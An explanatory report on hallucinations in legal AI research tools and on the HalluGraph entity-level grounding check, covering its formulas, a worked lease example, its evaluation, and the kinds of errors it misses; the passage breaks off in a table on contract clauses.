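# Entity-Level Grounding Checks as Audit Trails for Legal AI: What They Show and What Traceability Requires

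## What are grounding checks and audit trails, and why does legal work need them?

A grounding check tests whether source documents support text written by an AI system. An audit trail is a record that lets an outsider reconstruct how a result was produced. Lawyers have reason to want both because a legal argument persuades only if the reader can trace each statement to the authority behind it. Language models (programs that generate text by predicting likely words) sometimes produce statements with no authority behind them, commonly called hallucinations.

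The problem became widely known in 2023, when a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, now keeps a database of court decisions that deal with such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 cases in November 2026. Most involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

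The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, and Charlotin mostly credits better models. But *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall in the rate of hallucinated legal citations across eight generations of ChatGPT. Both findings can be right, because Charlotin counts cases in which a court noticed a problem, while the other study measures what the models produce. A court is also more likely to notice a case that doesn't exist than a real case that a brief describes wrongly, and the second kind of error was the hardest to detect for every system the study tested.

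### How a RAG system produces a legal answer

Most legal research tools built on language models use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component first picks out documents that look relevant to the question, and the language model then uses the question and those documents to write an answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an open-book exam. If asked what year the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, a model on its own has to rely on what it learned in training, which may be very little for an obscure case. A RAG system looks up the case and gives the model the record.

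In practice the model rarely sees whole documents. In *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) followed a typical method, cutting the legal text into overlapping passages of 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and giving the model the ten passages that the search ranked highest. On the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a keyword search found passages covering 82 to 86% of the points in the reference answers, while a search by similarity of meaning covered only about 66%. The model must either omit whatever the search misses or supply it from memory.

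Retrieval can also return the wrong case. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI, a research tool from LexisNexis, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool answered with *Luther v. Locke*. The case and its citation are real, but a different judge decided it, so a lawyer who checked only that the case existed would have missed the error.

### What a citation tells the reader

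Lawyers used citations to trace statements to their sources long before AI. Boston College's law library guide describes a citation as a reference to an authority that establishes or supports the proposition argued. It consists of the authority's name, its location in a published set and a date. In *Kontrick v. Ryan*, 540 U.S. 443, 447–48 (2004), the parties' names come first, followed by the volume number (540), the abbreviated name of the reporter (U.S., for the *United States Reports*) and the page on which the opinion begins (443). A reporter is a series that publishes a court's opinions. The year comes last, in brackets, preceded by the court's name if it isn't clear from the reporter.

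The numbers 447–48 are the pinpoint. Peking University School of Transnational Law's *Citing Cases* guide explains that a pinpoint directs the reader to the specific pages that relate to the cited proposition. Statute citations use section numbers for the same purpose, as in 28 U.S.C. § 2254(d). Without a pinpoint, the reader may have to read the whole opinion to find the relevant passage.

An author who cites a page asserts that it supports the statement, but the citation doesn't prove that it does. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, a Thomson Reuters tool, once generated the statement that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back "any part" of the loan money, and cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States*. The case exists and concerns exactly this issue, but the Court held the opposite at page 642 of volume 572, as Magesh and colleagues showed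 by quoting the passage. Because their correction includes a pinpoint citation, anyone can open page 642 and check what the Court held.

### True, supported by the documents, supported by the citation

In this report, an assertion is one statement of law or fact that a reader can check separately. The reader can check whether it is true, whether the documents supplied to the model support it, and whether the source it cites supports it. The answers often agree, so it is easy to use one as a substitute for the others.

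Magesh and colleagues separate correctness from groundedness. They call a response correct if it is factually accurate and relevant to the query, and incorrect if it contains any inaccurate information. They then grade the correct responses for groundedness. A grounded response makes valid references to relevant legal documents for its key factual propositions. A misgrounded response cites a source but misinterprets it, or cites one that doesn't apply. An ungrounded response has no citations for its key propositions. They define a hallucination as a response that is either incorrect or misgrounded. They count an ungrounded response only as incomplete, because it makes no false claim about a source.

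Their example is the statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. The statement is correct and grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a 1966 decision about police questioning, it is still correct but misgrounded. This can happen even when *Obergefell* is among the documents the model retrieved, so that the supplied documents support the statement but the cited source doesn't.

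A statement can also be false even when the documents support it. Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law on abortion restrictions, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The tool linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real decision that no court had overruled, and relied on that decision's description of *Casey*. Software that compared the answer with the retrieved text could easily have passed it.

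This difference is easy to miss because "grounded" has two meanings. Computer scientists generally use it to mean that an answer sticks to the documents supplied, whatever their quality. Magesh and colleagues use it to mean that the answer rests on law that governs the question. An answer can be grounded in the first sense and still be useless in court, for instance because every retrieved case comes from the wrong jurisdiction.

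In Das and colleagues' benchmark, one system combined keyword search with OpenAI's GPT-5. The retrieved GDPR passages supported more than 90% of the claims in its answers, but reference answers validated by a legal expert supported 49.6%. The remaining claims aren't necessarily wrong, since a long answer will contain many true points that a short reference answer leaves out. Still, a high score against the retrieved text is not evidence that the system answered the question correctly.

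### How often the answers go wrong

The best-known error rates for legal RAG tools describe products as they were in spring 2024. Magesh and colleagues ran 202 queries between March and May of that year and graded the responses by hand. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of them, and Westlaw's tool on about 33%. The result mattered because vendors were advertising "hallucination-free" citations at the time. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* also reports a July 2025 test by the evaluation company Vals AI, in which legal AI tools scored 78 to 81% for accuracy, ChatGPT with web search 80% and human lawyers 69%. The two tests used different questions and scoring, so they don't establish a trend.

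A more recent study is more useful here because it counts individual claims as well as whole answers. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, University of Luxembourg, August 2026) tested eight RAG systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four language models. The systems answered 317 questions with known answers, 149 in English on the GDPR and 168 in French on Luxembourg's civil law. Software split each answer into claims and counted a claim as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supported it.

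Keyword search with GPT-5 had the lowest claim-level rate on the GDPR, 1.5%. Yet 20.1% of its answers, 30 out of 149, contained at least one unsupported claim. The reason is length: its answers averaged 17.9 claims. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, the chance that an 18-claim answer contained at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.015)^18 ≈ 0.24,

or 24%, a little above what the researchers observed. On the civil law questions the same system had a similar claim-level rate, 1.2%, but averaged only 7.5 claims per answer, and 8.3% of its answers were affected. The same arithmetic predicts about 9%.

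The answer-level figure matters more to a lawyer because one bad proposition can spoil a brief. Half of the 30 affected GDPR answers contained exactly one unsupported claim. The answer doesn't mark which of the eighteen claims is unsupported, so the lawyer has to check them all or have a record that narrows the search.

These figures come from four models, all since replaced by newer ones that the researchers did not test. GPT-4 also drafted the benchmark's questions. On a separate set that a legal expert wrote by hand, keyword search with GPT-5 did worse per claim on the GDPR, with 7.2% of claims unsupported. Those answers were much shorter, and 22.5% of them contained at least one unsupported claim. The software that judged the claims also makes mistakes, which affects the counts. The exact percentages will date quickly, but in any system, longer answers have more chances to include an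 unsupported claim, however low the error rate per claim.

### The vocabulary of automatic checks

Checking eighteen claims by hand is slow, and that is the case for automating it. The tools draw on a few standard techniques.

Entity extraction picks out items in a text and labels each with a type. It would find an organization, a person, an amount and a date in the sentence "Harbor Ltd. shall pay Ms. Chen $4,000 on 1 March." An entity-level grounding check then looks for those items in the source documents. If the source lease has $4,500 instead, the check can flag $4,000 as missing from the lease.

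A knowledge graph adds the connections between entities, representing each entity as a point and each relation as a labelled arrow. An arrow and the two entities it connects form a triple, such as (Harbor Ltd., shall pay, Ms. Chen). Reversing the arrow keeps the same entities but means that Ms. Chen owes the money.

Natural language inference, or NLI, works on whole statements. A model compares a source passage with an assertion and classifies their relationship as entailment, contradiction or, if neither applies, neutral. For example, a lease clause that lets the tenant terminate on 60 days' notice entails that the tenant can terminate. It contradicts the statement that the lease gives the tenant no right to terminate, and it is neutral on whether the tenant must pay a fee for doing so.

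Researchers often summarize the performance of such checks with the AUC, short for "area under the curve". If a check gives higher scores to answers that look sound, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sound answer scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means the check always ranks the pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. But a law firm using the check has to choose a cut-off score below which it flags an answer, and the AUC doesn't show how the check performs at that cut-off. The cut-off determines both the recall (the share of real errors flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of sound answers flagged by mistake). Two checks with the same AUC can differ a good deal on both.

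### What auditors mean by an audit trail

An audit trail lets an auditor who doubts a figure in a company's accounts follow it back through the ledger to the invoice. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, defines an audit trail as a chronological record of system activities that is independently verifiable and "sufficient to permit reconstruction, review, and examination" of a transaction from its start to its final results. The *audit log* entry from NIST, the US government's standards institute, also includes a chronological record, along with documentary evidence of specific events. The *audit trail* entry in ATIS's telecommunications glossary includes data linking a sequence of events, which someone can use to trace what affected the contents of a record.

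An outsider can verify little from a record that its keeper can secretly change, so an audit trail also has to show any tampering. For AI-written legal text, an audit trail is a time-ordered, tamper-evident record from which a third party can reconstruct what the system produced, which documents it drew on, and who checked the output.

An error score differs from an audit trail. If a tool gives an answer a grounding score of 0.94, most of what the tool looked for probably turned up. But the score doesn't identify the passage behind the fourth sentence, the version of the statute that the system retrieved, or the associate who read the answer before filing. An answer with a complete audit trail can still be wrong. For example, the trail might show that the system retrieved *Reynolds*, took the *Casey* standard from it, and passed the result to a lawyer who approved it. Anyone could then see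 where the mistake came in.

Makers of grounding checks sometimes promise an audit trail as well. Noël, Sedou and colleagues (2025) present HalluGraph, a tool that scores an answer by comparing its entities and relations with those in the source documents. They write that it enables "full audit trails from generated assertions back to source passages". If so, a reader should be able to trace any assertion in an answer, including those the tool did not flag, to the passage that supports it.

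## How does an entity-level grounding check work?

HalluGraph is based on the idea that a faithful legal answer reuses the names, dates and amounts in its source and keeps the connections between them. Noël and colleagues at the consulting firm Devoteam published the method in December 2025. After the language model has written an answer, the check turns the retrieved documents, the user's question and the answer each into a knowledge graph, then measures how much of the answer's graph also appears in the other two.

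### From text to graph

To build each graph, spaCy, a widely used open-source library for processing language, first finds the entities. Noël and colleagues added legal types, such as statutory provisions, to spaCy's usual entity types of persons, organizations and dates. A small language model, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, then lists the relations between the entities as triples.

They chose a generative model, which writes text, over a classifier such as LegalBERT, which sorts text into fixed categories. Contracts contain many relations that nobody could list in advance, such as "contingent upon" or "subject to prior written consent", and a generative model can output these without a predefined list. However, it may word the same relation differently in two texts, for example "shall pay" in the lease and "owes" in the answer.

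Das and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B, but on writing answers instead of triples. It had the worst result on the GDPR when paired with search by similarity of meaning, with at least one unsupported claim in 48.3% of its answers. Listing the relations in a text is probably easier than answering a legal question, so that figure doesn't apply to extraction. But any relation that the extractor invents or misses still directly affects the score.

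### The formulas

Entity Grounding (EG) is a simple fraction:

EG = answer entities with a match in the documents or the question ÷ all answer entities

Two entities match if they have the same type and the same text after normalization. Normalization usually means ignoring differences such as capital letters and extra spaces, but Noël and colleagues don't specify how far theirs goes. This matters because a lawyer would read "Westfield Properties" and "Westfield Properties LLC" as the same company, but a strict text comparison won't match them unless the software first removes the "LLC".

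Relation Preservation (RP) applies the same idea to the arrows of the graph:

RP = answer relations with a match in the documents or the question ÷ all answer relations

For two relations to match, the entities at both ends must match and the relation labels must be "compatible", a term the paper also does not define. If the answer contains no relations, calculating RP would require dividing by zero, so the tool leaves RP out of the total. There is no such rule for an answer without entities, although EG has the same problem.

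The Composite Fidelity Index (CFI) is a weighted average of the two:

CFI = α · EG + (1 − α) · RP

Noël and colleagues set the weight α by cross-validation, choosing it on one part of the data and testing it on another. It was typically about 0.7, because EG separated good answers from bad ones better than RP did.

### A worked example

Suppose a lease contains this sentence:

> Harbor Books Inc. shall pay Westfield Properties LLC $4,000 each month unless Westfield has failed to repair the roof.

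We count three entities (the two companies and the amount) and one relation, Harbor pays Westfield. A real extractor might also tag "each month" as a date or produce a triple about the roof, which would change the fractions but not the method.

An answer that restates the whole sentence, including the exception, contains all three entities and the relation, so EG is 3/3, RP is 1/1, and the composite is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.0.

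Now replace Westfield with "Parkview Realty Inc." throughout the answer. Harbor and the $4,000 are still in the lease but Parkview isn't, so EG falls to 2/3. The answer's only relation, Harbor pays Parkview, ends at a company that the lease never mentions, so RP is 0. The composite is

0.7 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 0 ≈ 0.47.

The single wrong name lowers the score twice, as an entity and as one end of a relation.

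The drop is this steep only because the answer is short. In a longer answer with 30 entities and 10 relations, the same mistake would affect one of each, giving an EG of 29/30, an RP of 9/10 and a composite of about 0.95. A firm with a cut-off of 0.9 would stop the short answer and let the long one through, even though both name the wrong landlord. A list of unmatched items would include Parkview in both cases.

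### What Proposition 1 proves

Noël and colleagues prove one theoretical guarantee (Proposition 1), that EG and RP both equal 1 if the answer's graph fits inside the combined graph of the documents and the question. The answer's graph fits if each of its entities corresponds to a distinct source entity with the same label, and each of its relations matches a source relation with the same label between the corresponding entities. The proof is simply that both fractions equal 1 when every entity and relation has a counterpart.

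The proposition needs a correction, however, because the paper defines an entity's label as its type, such as "organization". Parkview and Westfield are both organizations, so if labels carry only types, the graph of the false answer fits perfectly inside the lease's graph, even though the answer's EG is 2/3. The proposition holds if the label also includes the entity's name, which is presumably the intended meaning.

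They call a response that meets the condition "provably grounded", but their proof covers only two graphs and two scores. Whether the answer's text is faithful to the lease's text also depends on whether the extractors captured everything that matters, because a lease condition that never becomes a triple can't affect either score.

### The case for naming the missing item

The main argument for HalluGraph is that checks based on general similarity of meaning are bad at detecting swapped names. BERTScore, a common example, compares the two texts by representing their words as embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together for words used in similar contexts. If a sentence names Parkview instead of Westfield, it is still about a bookshop paying rent to a property company, so it still scores well.

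Noël and colleagues also argue that a reviewer can act on a warning that names the unsupported item. Their tool gives a reason for a low score, such as "missing entity: case name not in context", or a note that no retrieved paragraph supports the stated holding. For a citation like *Smith v. Jones*, 500 U.S. 123 (1995), it checks the retrieved documents for the parties' names, the reporter citation and the year. The relation check is meant to catch a contract answer that has all the names right but swaps tenant and landlord in a payment obligation. In the design they propose, an answer that scores above the cut-off goes to the user, while a low score triggers a new search or a human review.

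For flagged items, this is a good argument. A reviewer who learns that Parkview isn't in the lease can confirm it in seconds with a text search, without having to trust the score. If the check only labeled the whole paragraph a "contradiction," the reviewer would have to search for the problem. The flag would be even more useful if it also gave the name the lease uses in that position.

A grounding check can also produce this kind of flag without exact matching. *Graphing the Truth* (2025) describes GraphEval+, which also extracts triples from both the source and the output. For each output triple, it finds the source triples closest in meaning and has an NLI model judge whether they support it. "Owes" can then count as support for "shall pay", and the reviewer still gets a specific triple to look at. But the result depends on the NLI model's judgment, which is harder to confirm than a missing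 name.

Building graphs is also slower and more expensive than computing a similarity score, because each graph requires calls to a language model. Noël and colleagues suggest storing the graphs of frequently cited authorities so that the tool doesn't have to rebuild them.

### The evaluation

Noël and colleagues generated 550 question-answer pairs from 25 commercial leases and another 550 from 25 appellate opinions. They paired each correct answer with a false one, so half of the answers in the test were false. Each false answer either substituted an entity (their example replaces "Westfield Properties LLC" with "Parkview Realty Inc.") or introduced a logical contradiction, such as an inconsistent calculation. They compared HalluGraph with BERTScore and with BART-MNLI, an older inference model, and added two non-legal control sets. The figures are AUCs, so 0.5 is chance.

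| Test set | BERTScore | BART-MNLI | HalluGraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lease questions | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Case-law questions | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Control set on economics | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Control set on coral biology | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

BERTScore does about as badly as expected from the argument against it. The inference model is more competitive, trailing HalluGraph by only 0.02 on leases. HalluGraph's clear advantage comes from the case-law questions, but even there, its AUC of 0.84 means that it ranks about one pair in six in the wrong order.

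The case-law gap may be partly due to document length, since the opinions were longer than the leases and inference models have trouble with long source texts. *Graphing the Truth* cites this weakness as a reason to test each triple only against its closest matches.

A third baseline, plain entity overlap, divides the number of entities the two texts share by the number of distinct entities in both together. This formula penalizes short answers. A faithful answer that mentions 3 of a lease's 28 entities scores only 3/28, or 0.11. EG avoids the problem by dividing by the number of entities in the answer alone. The paper charts the gap between the average scores of true and false answers, which is wider under EG than under overlap, but it gives no AUC for overlap. That figure would have helped to show how much the graph adds to a simple search for names.

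When the team tested the components separately, EG alone reached an AUC of 0.87 and RP alone 0.65, compared with 0.89 for the composite. This suggests that the graph adds little. RP's low score is odd, because a substituted name should break any relation it belongs to, as in the lease example. If extraction were reliable, RP should catch many of the same errors as EG. The most likely explanation is that the small model often extracted triples from a correct answer that didn't match those from the source.

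Extraction also caused trouble on harder contracts. On an "extended" subset with convoluted clauses, the AUC fell from about 0.94 to 0.85. Noël and colleagues traced the drop to entities that the extractor had missed. In the lease example, if the extractor overlooks Westfield in the lease but finds it in the faithful answer, that answer gets an EG of 2/3, an RP of 0 and a composite of 0.47, exactly the score of the answer that names Parkview. (They blame the small language model for the missed entities, although by their own description spaCy does that part of the work.)

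On TruthfulQA, a general benchmark built around common misconceptions, HalluGraph's AUC was 0.42, below chance. The texts averaged 85 words and 6.2 entities, and more than 70% of them produced an empty or nearly empty graph. The team concludes that the method needs long texts with many entities, and results on its control sets did improve as the texts grew longer. But TruthfulQA also tests a different kind of error, since someone who repeats a popular myth usually gets the names right. The score alone doesn't establish whether the texts were too short or the metric doesn't measure this kind of error.

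### How far the results carry over to real errors

The test suits the metric very well, because EG measures whether the answer contains entities that the source lacks, and Noël and colleagues made many of their false answers by inserting such entities. EG will often catch a wrong calculation too, because the wrong total is a number that appears nowhere in the lease. They don't report separate results for substitutions and contradictions, so it is hard to tell how well the tool catches errors that introduce no new name or number. An AUC of 0.94 on this material is good evidence that the extraction and matching usually work, but much weaker evidence that the tool catches the mistakes language models make by themselves.

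In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) set a harder version of the same test. For some of their false claims about New York Court of Appeals decisions, they replaced a name with another from the same opinion. EG has nothing to flag in such a claim because the new name also appears in the opinion. Seven recent language models were given the full opinion and judged whether it supported the claim. On average, they judged 91% of these swaps correctly.

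Their results also show that the BART-MNLI baseline is dated, so beating it is no longer much of an achievement. The best of the seven models, a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash, correctly classified 97% of the 3,396 claims as supported, refuted or not found in the opinion. This doesn't prove that a language model would beat HalluGraph, because accuracy and AUC are different measures and the two data sets have nothing in common.

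Demir and Canbaz planted their errors too, a practice that has worried researchers for years. *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021) compared artificial errors with ones that summarization systems had made and found a significant mismatch. Detectors trained on the artificial errors did poorly on the real ones.

A recent comparison suggests that a detector can look nearly perfect on planted errors but be mediocre on natural ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports the F1 of a detector trained on several benchmarks, a score that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The detector reached 99.6% on HaluEval, whose false answers came from a model instructed to hallucinate, and 66 to 69% on benchmarks of natural errors. Some of that gap probably has other causes. HaluEval's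 source texts average 344 characters, against 1,300 and 9,300 in two of the benchmarks with natural errors, and half of its answers are false, compared with about a third in those two.

Belikova and Rykov (2026) explain in *Mycelium* that planted errors reflect the procedure that produced them, and a detector may learn to recognize that procedure. They also note that planting lets researchers choose which errors to cover and how many of each. Natural errors are harder to control, and people have to find and label them. Planted errors are a reasonable choice for a first test of a new metric, as long as nobody treats the score as a forecast of how the tool will do in a law office.

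The documents were also short. Noël and colleagues give their average length as 450 words in one place, and as 520 words for contracts and 650 for opinions in another. Either way, they are a page or two long. A commercial lease can run to dozens of pages, and a RAG system that passes ten 600-token excerpts to the model supplies roughly 4,500 words. Longer sources should help with empty graphs, but they also contain more names, so a wrong name in an answer is more likely to appear somewhere in the source and count as a match. The 1,100 pairs also cover less variety than their number suggests, because they come from 25 documents of each kind, with about 22 questions on each document.

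Finally, a flag is more likely to be correct in a balanced test than in practice. Suppose a firm picks a cut-off at which the check flags 80% of faulty answers and 20% of sound ones, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.89 allows. (The paper reports no recall or false positive rate at any cut-off.) If half of 1,000 answers are faulty, the check flags 400 faulty and 100 sound ones, so 80% of the flags are correct. In the test by Das and colleagues, 8.3% of the best system's answers to civil law questions contained an unsupported claim. At that rate, the same check would flag about 66 faulty and 183 sound answers out of 1,000. Only 27% of the flags would be correct, so a lawyer would have to look into nearly four to find one real problem.

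### Do graph signals hold up across models?

The planted errors do not show whether a graph check works equally well on answers from different language models. Shen (2026) studied this in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using a different kind of graph. The graph's points are the question, the retrieved passages and the sentences of the answer, except very short ones. Two points are connected if their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.4, where 1 is the maximum.

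The Evidence Graph Consistency (EGC) score is high when most of the answer's sentences connect to a passage, when they connect to many passages, and when a path leads from the question to each of them. It is low when sentences stand alone:

EGC = (coverage + support density + connectivity − isolation) / 3

Shen applied this to 5,767 answers from RAGTruth, a public collection in which people marked naturally occurring unsupported passages in answers by six models. If the score works, sound answers should average higher than faulty ones. They did for the three Llama-2 models, by 0.007 to 0.029. For Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, faulty answers averaged higher, by 0.038 in GPT-4's case.

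Shen's explanation is that the models make different kinds of errors. When a Llama-2 model makes something up, it tends to depart from the wording of the passages, and the graph splits into disconnected parts. GPT-4 stays close to the source's wording but adds an extra claim. When asked how to clean under a laptop keyboard without removing the keys, it added a step that no passage supported, and the answer still got the maximum score of 1.00.

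The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for the reversal is fragile. The test portion contained 146 answers from GPT-4. If 4.4% of them were faulty, as in the full set, the reversal for GPT-4 rests on about six faulty answers. The reversal also depends on the similarity threshold. Shen repeated the analysis at several thresholds and considers the split unlikely to be a trivial artifact, since 0.4 was the only one at which all six models fitted the pattern. At 0.7, however, sound answers scored higher than faulty ones for every model, and all six gaps were larger than at 0.4. A reader could as easily conclude that 0.4 was too low for the GPT models.

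HalluGraph matches names instead of embeddings, so the result doesn't apply to it directly. GPT-4's type of error is still relevant, because an answer that keeps to the source's names while adding a false step would also score well on EG. Noël and colleagues created the errors in their test by altering correct answers, so the test could not have revealed a difference between models. A firm that switches the language model behind its research tool would be wise to retest its grounding check on the new model's output.

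Outside researchers can now examine HalluGraph more easily. In the first version of the paper, the team promised to release code and data on acceptance. When it presented the work at the AAAI conference in January 2026, it announced that the code, the data set and an interactive demo were public. The main results were the same as in the first version. No independent replication seems to have appeared. The most useful one would test the tool on full-length leases and opinions, using errors that current models made on their own, and report recall and false positives at a fixed cut-off.

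## What does an entity-level check miss, and what does it leave on record?

An answer can take every name and number from the lease and still misstate what the lease says. Entity Grounding (EG) can't detect this mistake because its formula uses only the list of entities in the answer. Two answers with the same list get the same EG, even if they disagree about who pays whom.

Researchers knew of this limit before HalluGraph. A survey, *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation* (2022), describes an earlier metric that, like EG, measures the share of names in the output that have a match in the source. The survey treats separately the case where the entities all occur in the source but the relation between them doesn't. *BUMP* (2022), a benchmark for testing such metrics, calls a wrong entity "extrinsic" if it is absent from the source and "intrinsic" if it is present. An extrinsic error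 lowers EG as long as the extractor finds the entity, but an intrinsic error leaves EG unchanged.

### The lease, rearranged

Four answers about the Harbor Books lease show the effect:

| Answer | EG | RP | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the whole sentence | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Names Parkview as the landlord | 2/3 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Has Westfield pay Harbor | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Leaves out the "unless" clause | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

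An answer that reverses payer and payee loses credit for its only relation, but its composite score is still well above the score for an answer with a wrong name. A firm with a cut-off of 0.6 would block the Parkview answer but accept the claim that the landlord owes the tenant rent. In an answer with ten relations, one reversal would lower RP to 9/10 and the composite to 0.97.

Noël and colleagues meant the relation check to catch this swap. The check does lower the score, but it has only 30% of the weight.

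Amounts can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the lease also requires an $8,000 deposit, and the answer gives that figure as the monthly rent. EG is 1 because $8,000 is in the lease. If the extractor's only triple is (Harbor, shall pay, Westfield), RP is also 1, because a triple links only two entities and this one leaves out the amount. Adding the triple (Harbor, shall pay, $8,000) may not help, because it is true of the deposit and would match.

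### Negation, permission and conditions

Whether RP catches a subtler change depends on what the extractor writes on the arrow and which labels count as "compatible".

If an answer says Harbor shall *not* pay Westfield and the extractor writes "shall not pay", the matcher can reject the triple. Older extractors didn't reliably keep the "not". *Modality and Negation in Event Extraction* (2021) reports that one of them, OLLIE, produced the relation both with and without the negating word. In the lease example, only one of those triples would match, giving an RP of 1/2 and a composite of 0.85. HalluGraph's language model may well do better, but Noël and colleagues don't report how often it keeps the "not".

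Changing "shall" to "may" turns a duty into a choice. *MIST* (2022), a study of modal verbs in scientific writing, reports that two common extractors leave the verb in the label, so "X may influence Y" becomes (X, may influence, Y). RP could then compare "may pay" with "shall pay". A matcher should accept "owes" for "shall pay", but one loose enough to do so may also accept "may pay". A strict matcher will reject both. Another extractor, MinIE, gives each triple a separate value for certainty or possibility. This design is cleaner, but a lawyer would need values for duty, permission and prohibition.

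Conditions are harder, because a plain triple has no place for them. *A Survey on Open Information Extraction* (2018) criticizes early extractors for ignoring the context in which a statement holds. OLLIE addressed this by attaching a modifier, so that the triple about Romney's election as president kept the condition that he win five key states. TRACE-KG, the system presented in *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues, 2026), turns technical documents into graphs and gives every relation eight fields for qualifiers such as time limits and conditions. In tests, a judge could confirm 91.4% of facts from the source using the graph alone. Without qualifiers the share fell to 82.4%, a larger drop than removing any other component caused.

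HalluGraph's arrows have only a label. The extractor can still put a condition into that label or into a separate triple, and RP might then fall if the answer changes the condition. If the answer drops the condition, its triple disappears too, and RP counts only relations that the answer contains. The omission would lower RP only if the lease's label were "shall pay unless" and the matcher did not count "shall pay" as a match.

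An answer that presents a dissent as the holding misattributes it. Appellate decisions often include the majority opinion and the dissent in one document. If the dissenting judge writes that the landlord owes damages, the source graph contains that relation, and an answer that states it as the law will match. RP could catch the error only if every triple recorded whose view it was. Noël and colleagues say that RP checks whether the source supports an attributed holding ("the Court held that ..."), but a holding is a whole proposition, and HalluGraph's arrows connect entities.

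Both formulas divide by what the answer contains, so neither penalizes an omission. Dividing by the contents of the source would fix this, but then a correct one-line reply to a narrow question would fail. Someone has to decide which parts of the lease the question calls for, which can't be done by counting matches.

### Mistakes in the question and empty graphs

Both formulas also treat whatever is in the user's question as grounded. This is reasonable because answers naturally repeat names from the question, and some of those names, such as a client's, may not appear in the retrieved documents.

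But suppose a user asks why Harbor has to pay Parkview Realty $4,000 a month, and the answer explains the duty without correcting the name. The question now contains both Parkview and the relation Harbor pays Parkview. EG and RP are therefore both 1, and the answer that scored 0.47 gets 1.0 because its error was already in the question. Das and colleagues asked language models how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, which it doesn't, and many of the models built on the false premise. HalluGraph could reduce the problem by reporting matches in the question separately from matches in the documents.

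The composite score can also be misleading when the extractor finds no relations in the answer. The tool then leaves RP out, which presumably makes EG the whole score. If the extractor overlooks the answer's one triple, which has Westfield paying Harbor, that mistake raises the composite from 0.7 to 1.0. Noël and colleagues adopted the rule to keep sparse graphs from adding noise, which is reasonable for a research metric, but a law firm would be better off if the tool marked such an answer as unchecked.

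### Can language models catch what EG can't?

PARCEL, the benchmark on which Demir and Canbaz tested seven language models, includes several of these errors. Its claims imitate explanatory parentheticals, the short notes that lawyers put after a citation to say what the case stands for, such as "(holding that ...)". Demir and Canbaz collected 180 good examples from appellate briefs. They had a language model write 849 accurate claims about 85 New York Court of Appeals decisions from 2024 and 2025, and alter them in seven ways to make false ones.

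The middle column gives the average accuracy of the seven models. The last column is derived from the definition of EG because Demir and Canbaz did not test HalluGraph.

| Alteration | Models' accuracy | New entity for EG to flag? |
|---|---|---|
| Name replaced with another from the same opinion | 91% | No |
| Outcome reversed ("affirmed" to "reversed") | 96% | No |
| Condition changed ("admissible if" to "admissible regardless of") | 97% | No |
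| Majority's holding attributed to the dissent, or the reverse | 86% | Usually not |
| Added precedent that the opinion never cites | 72% | Yes |
| Added detail, such as a filing date or the trial judge's name | 81% | Usually |
| Claim that the court declined to address an argument it never discussed | 80% | Usually not |

The two kinds of check complement each other well. The models did best on reversed outcomes and changed conditions, where EG has nothing to flag. They did worst on added precedents, which EG should catch easily because the added case's name isn't in the opinion. Both kinds of check are weak on misattributed holdings. Two of the seven models got only 77% of them right, although the best got 98%.

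Models also have more trouble noticing that support is missing than noticing a contradiction. On average they accepted 4.3% of the claims that the opinion contradicted, but 15.4% of those it didn't address. The spread between models on the unaddressed claims was enormous, from 3.7% for Gemini 3 Flash to 48.8% for Llama 3.3 70B. (Gemini 3 Flash may have had an advantage. Demir and Canbaz used it to collect the example claims and apparently also to write the test claims.)

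Some of the mistakes come from applying legal knowledge that isn't in the opinion. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The opinion mentions only a violation of Vehicle and Traffic Law § 600 (2) (a), which is the section on that offense. Most of the models marked the claim as supported. Demir and Canbaz count it as an error because the description isn't in the opinion, which is the right standard for anyone who wants to trace a statement to its source.

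### Dropped conditions and invented ones

PARCEL's false claims are all deliberate. The best evidence on mistakes that models make by themselves when they read contracts comes from *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026). Four models looked for 41 types of clause in 510 expert-annotated commercial contracts. A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each correctly detected clause with the experts' version.

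It rejected the content of 51 to 57% of these clauses, depending on the model. The rate varied much more by type of clause:

| Type of clause | Content rejected |
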